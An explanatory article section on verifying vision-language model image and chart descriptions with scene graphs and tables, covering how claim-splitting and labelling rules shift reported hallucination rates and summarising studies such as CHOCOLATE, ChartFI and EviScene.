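### Posters, signs and accidents

The triple (tiger, on, poster) has the same form as (cat, on, sofa), so a matcher would accept the claim that there is a tiger in the bedroom. Mirrors cause a similar problem, since a woman and her reflection can become two women in the graph. One remedy would be to give the poster or the mirror a separate graph, so that its contents don't count as part of the room. The program would then need to decide which graph a claim is about, because "there is a tiger" may be a fair description of the poster.

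A graph can store the words on a sign as an attribute, but someone has to read them correctly first. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which describes a shared task on detecting hallucinations, treats misread text as a separate type of error. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) found that most captioning models make more mistakes on images of text and on illustrations than on images of buildings and scenery.

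Text also seems to make checking harder. *IntroConformal* has a model describe an image, then prompts it to answer whether each of its claims is true. The probability of "yes" is the claim's score. For LLaVA-1.5, a randomly chosen true claim outscored a randomly chosen false one 82% of the time on photographs but only 73% of the time on scanned invoices. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the figures were 76% and 68%. The claims about invoices were of a different kind, so reading may not account for the whole gap.

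The triple (tray, above, waiter) fits both a waiter carrying a tray over his head and one who has tripped. An event graph would add a node for the fall, link the waiter to it, and perhaps link the fall to what happened before and after. A program could then check the claim that he tripped. But whoever builds the graph has to infer the fall from a single frame, and the waiter's intentions are even less certain.

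### Mood, jokes and claims removed in advance

Claims about mood are difficult to label consistently. Two examples in *IntroConformal*, from an older set of labelled claims, illustrate this. A model's claim that a photograph of baseball players captured their "camaraderie and teamwork" was labelled false, while its claim that a scene with a pizza was set in a "cozy and inviting atmosphere" was labelled true. LLaVA-1.5 gave the first claim the higher score, 0.88 against 0.83.

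The graph of a visual joke or metaphor may at least contain the clues to its meaning. A language model given (cigarettes, in, revolver) might well infer the message, and LLaVA-1.5 did better on the strange pictures in WHOOPS! when it wrote a graph first. The graph is therefore evidence for an interpretation, but looking up facts in the graph can't confirm that interpretation.

A check can avoid these disputes by removing such claims first. The claim-splitting prompt in *IntroConformal* tells the parser to omit interpretive or evaluative claims that the image alone can't verify, such as "a majestic sight", and to turn hedged claims into plain assertions. A second prompt, used to label claims about close-up images of birds, cars and dogs, counts a claim as false if it is "not visually verifiable".

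These rules can change the reported error rate considerably. Suppose a description contains 15 plain claims, two of them false, and five claims about mood or meaning, three of which most people would reject:

| Treatment | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People judge all the claims | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| The parser omits the five interpretive claims | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| They stay in and count as false because nobody can verify them | 7 of 20 | 35% |

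Hedged claims also affect the error rate. If the description also contains four guesses marked "possibly", two of them wrong, restating them as facts raises the rate from 13% to 21% (4 of 19), even though the model may have been right to be unsure about all four. Two studies of the same descriptions could therefore report very different error rates, and their rates are comparable only if they split and labelled the claims in the same way.

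*IntroConformal* also offers a statistical guarantee, but only for claims still on the list. It uses 400 labelled images to choose a threshold, then discards every claim that scores below it. At the setting tested, there is at least a 90% chance that the threshold keeps the expected share of false claims per response to 17% or less. Here "false" means labelled false, and most of the labels come from AI models. One person reviewed 372 of the newer labels and agreed with 86% of them.

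A response that loses all its claims counts as having no errors, which lowers the average further. For LLaVA-1.5 on photographs, the average error was 5.4%, but 25% of the responses had lost every claim. Among the rest, the average was 5.4 / 0.75, or 7.2%. The effect is much larger for the older method in the same comparison, where CLIP scores the claims. Its average error was 10.2%, but 57% of the responses had lost every claim, so on average about 24% of the claims in each remaining response were false.

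### Charts

Charts suit structured checking much better, because they usually display a table of numbers. If a program can recover the table, it can check most claims about values, ranks and trends by calculation. Nobody has to record how each pair of bars compares, because that follows from their values.

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 1,187 chart captions from six captioning systems. Annotators marked wrong values, labels and trends, wrong magnitudes (such as "sharply" for a gentle change), information that wasn't in the chart, and nonsense. They found at least one factual error in 82% of the captions and in 52% of the sentences. GPT-4V and Google's Bard, the strongest general models in the study, made errors in 81% of their captions. The resulting dataset is called CHOCOLATE.

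To correct the captions, Huang and colleagues trained a model to convert a chart into a table. GPT-4 then compares the caption with the table, explains the errors and rewrites the caption. In one example, a caption gave crime (44%) and rising prices (40%) as the issues people considered most important. The table-based system replaced them with the correct answers, health and social security (47%) and the environment (39%). When GPT-4V was asked to correct the caption from the image, it only changed the order of the wrong figures.

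Human annotators checked corrected captions for 90 charts. Those corrected by the table-based system had about half the error rate of those corrected by GPT-4V, and hardly any wrong trends. GPT-4V was better at removing information that wasn't in the chart.

The method depends on the quality of the table. On one part of the dataset, GPT-4V, used as an automatic judge, accepted 23.5% of the captions before correction and 39.3% after it. When the tables came from DePlot, an older chart reader, it accepted only 22.5% after correction, which was no improvement. GPT-4V also accepted 52.4% of the captions it had corrected itself. Huang and colleagues think it favours its own corrections, so the human comparison is more reliable.

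Chart descriptions have improved a lot since then. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, tested models on 896 complex charts from research papers, and 95% of the individual statements in GPT-5.4's descriptions were correct. The 16 descriptions they used to test their checking methods had about 59 checkable points each. If GPT-5.4's descriptions have about as many, a 5% error rate still means about three errors in each.

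Tables have also lost their advantage as a check, at least on charts this complex. Wang, Shao and colleagues compared four methods on those 16 descriptions. The best one gave a multimodal model the chart and the whole description. It found 88% of the errors and had an F1 score of 0.91. Methods that extracted a table and wrote code to check the claims did worse, because both the tables and the code contained mistakes. Splitting the description also caused errors. When "significantly increase" became "increases", the check could no longer detect that the increase was small. The method that used both splitting and code found 73% of the errors.

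The table would still be the better reference if the chart's maker supplied it, because nobody would have to recover it from the image.

### Facts outside the image

Some facts aren't in the image at all, such as when it was taken or whether it is authentic. The graph would be the same whether the woman stood beside her bicycle last week or ten years ago.

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether the situation in an image is real and keeps this question separate from the description of the scene. In one of its tools, a multimodal model lists up to 16 entities with their boxes, attributes and relations. The instructions forbid using relations to infer where the image came from, who made it, how it was made or whether it is authentic. A separate tool reads any text, and the output has an extra field for details that don't fit into an entity or a relation.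 To check the facts, the system searches the web, reads pages and compares the image with others.

The researchers tested it on 1,527 images and counted how often a model reached the right verdict and gave sufficient grounds for it. Eleven models that had only the image did so in 1.7% to 9.1% of cases. With the tools, the figures ranged from 32.7% to 52.3%. Accuracy on the verdict alone improved much less; GPT-5.5's, averaged over real and false situations, rose from 75.9% to 78.1%. Models can evidently often guess the verdict from the image and their training, but they can rarely justify it without outside evidence. Removing web search from the highest-scoring system lowered its share of correct and justified verdicts from 52.3% to 35.9%.

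One of the test images concerns a museum, and the question is whether the museum had opened or was still under construction. A graph could correctly list every person and object in the picture without answering that question.
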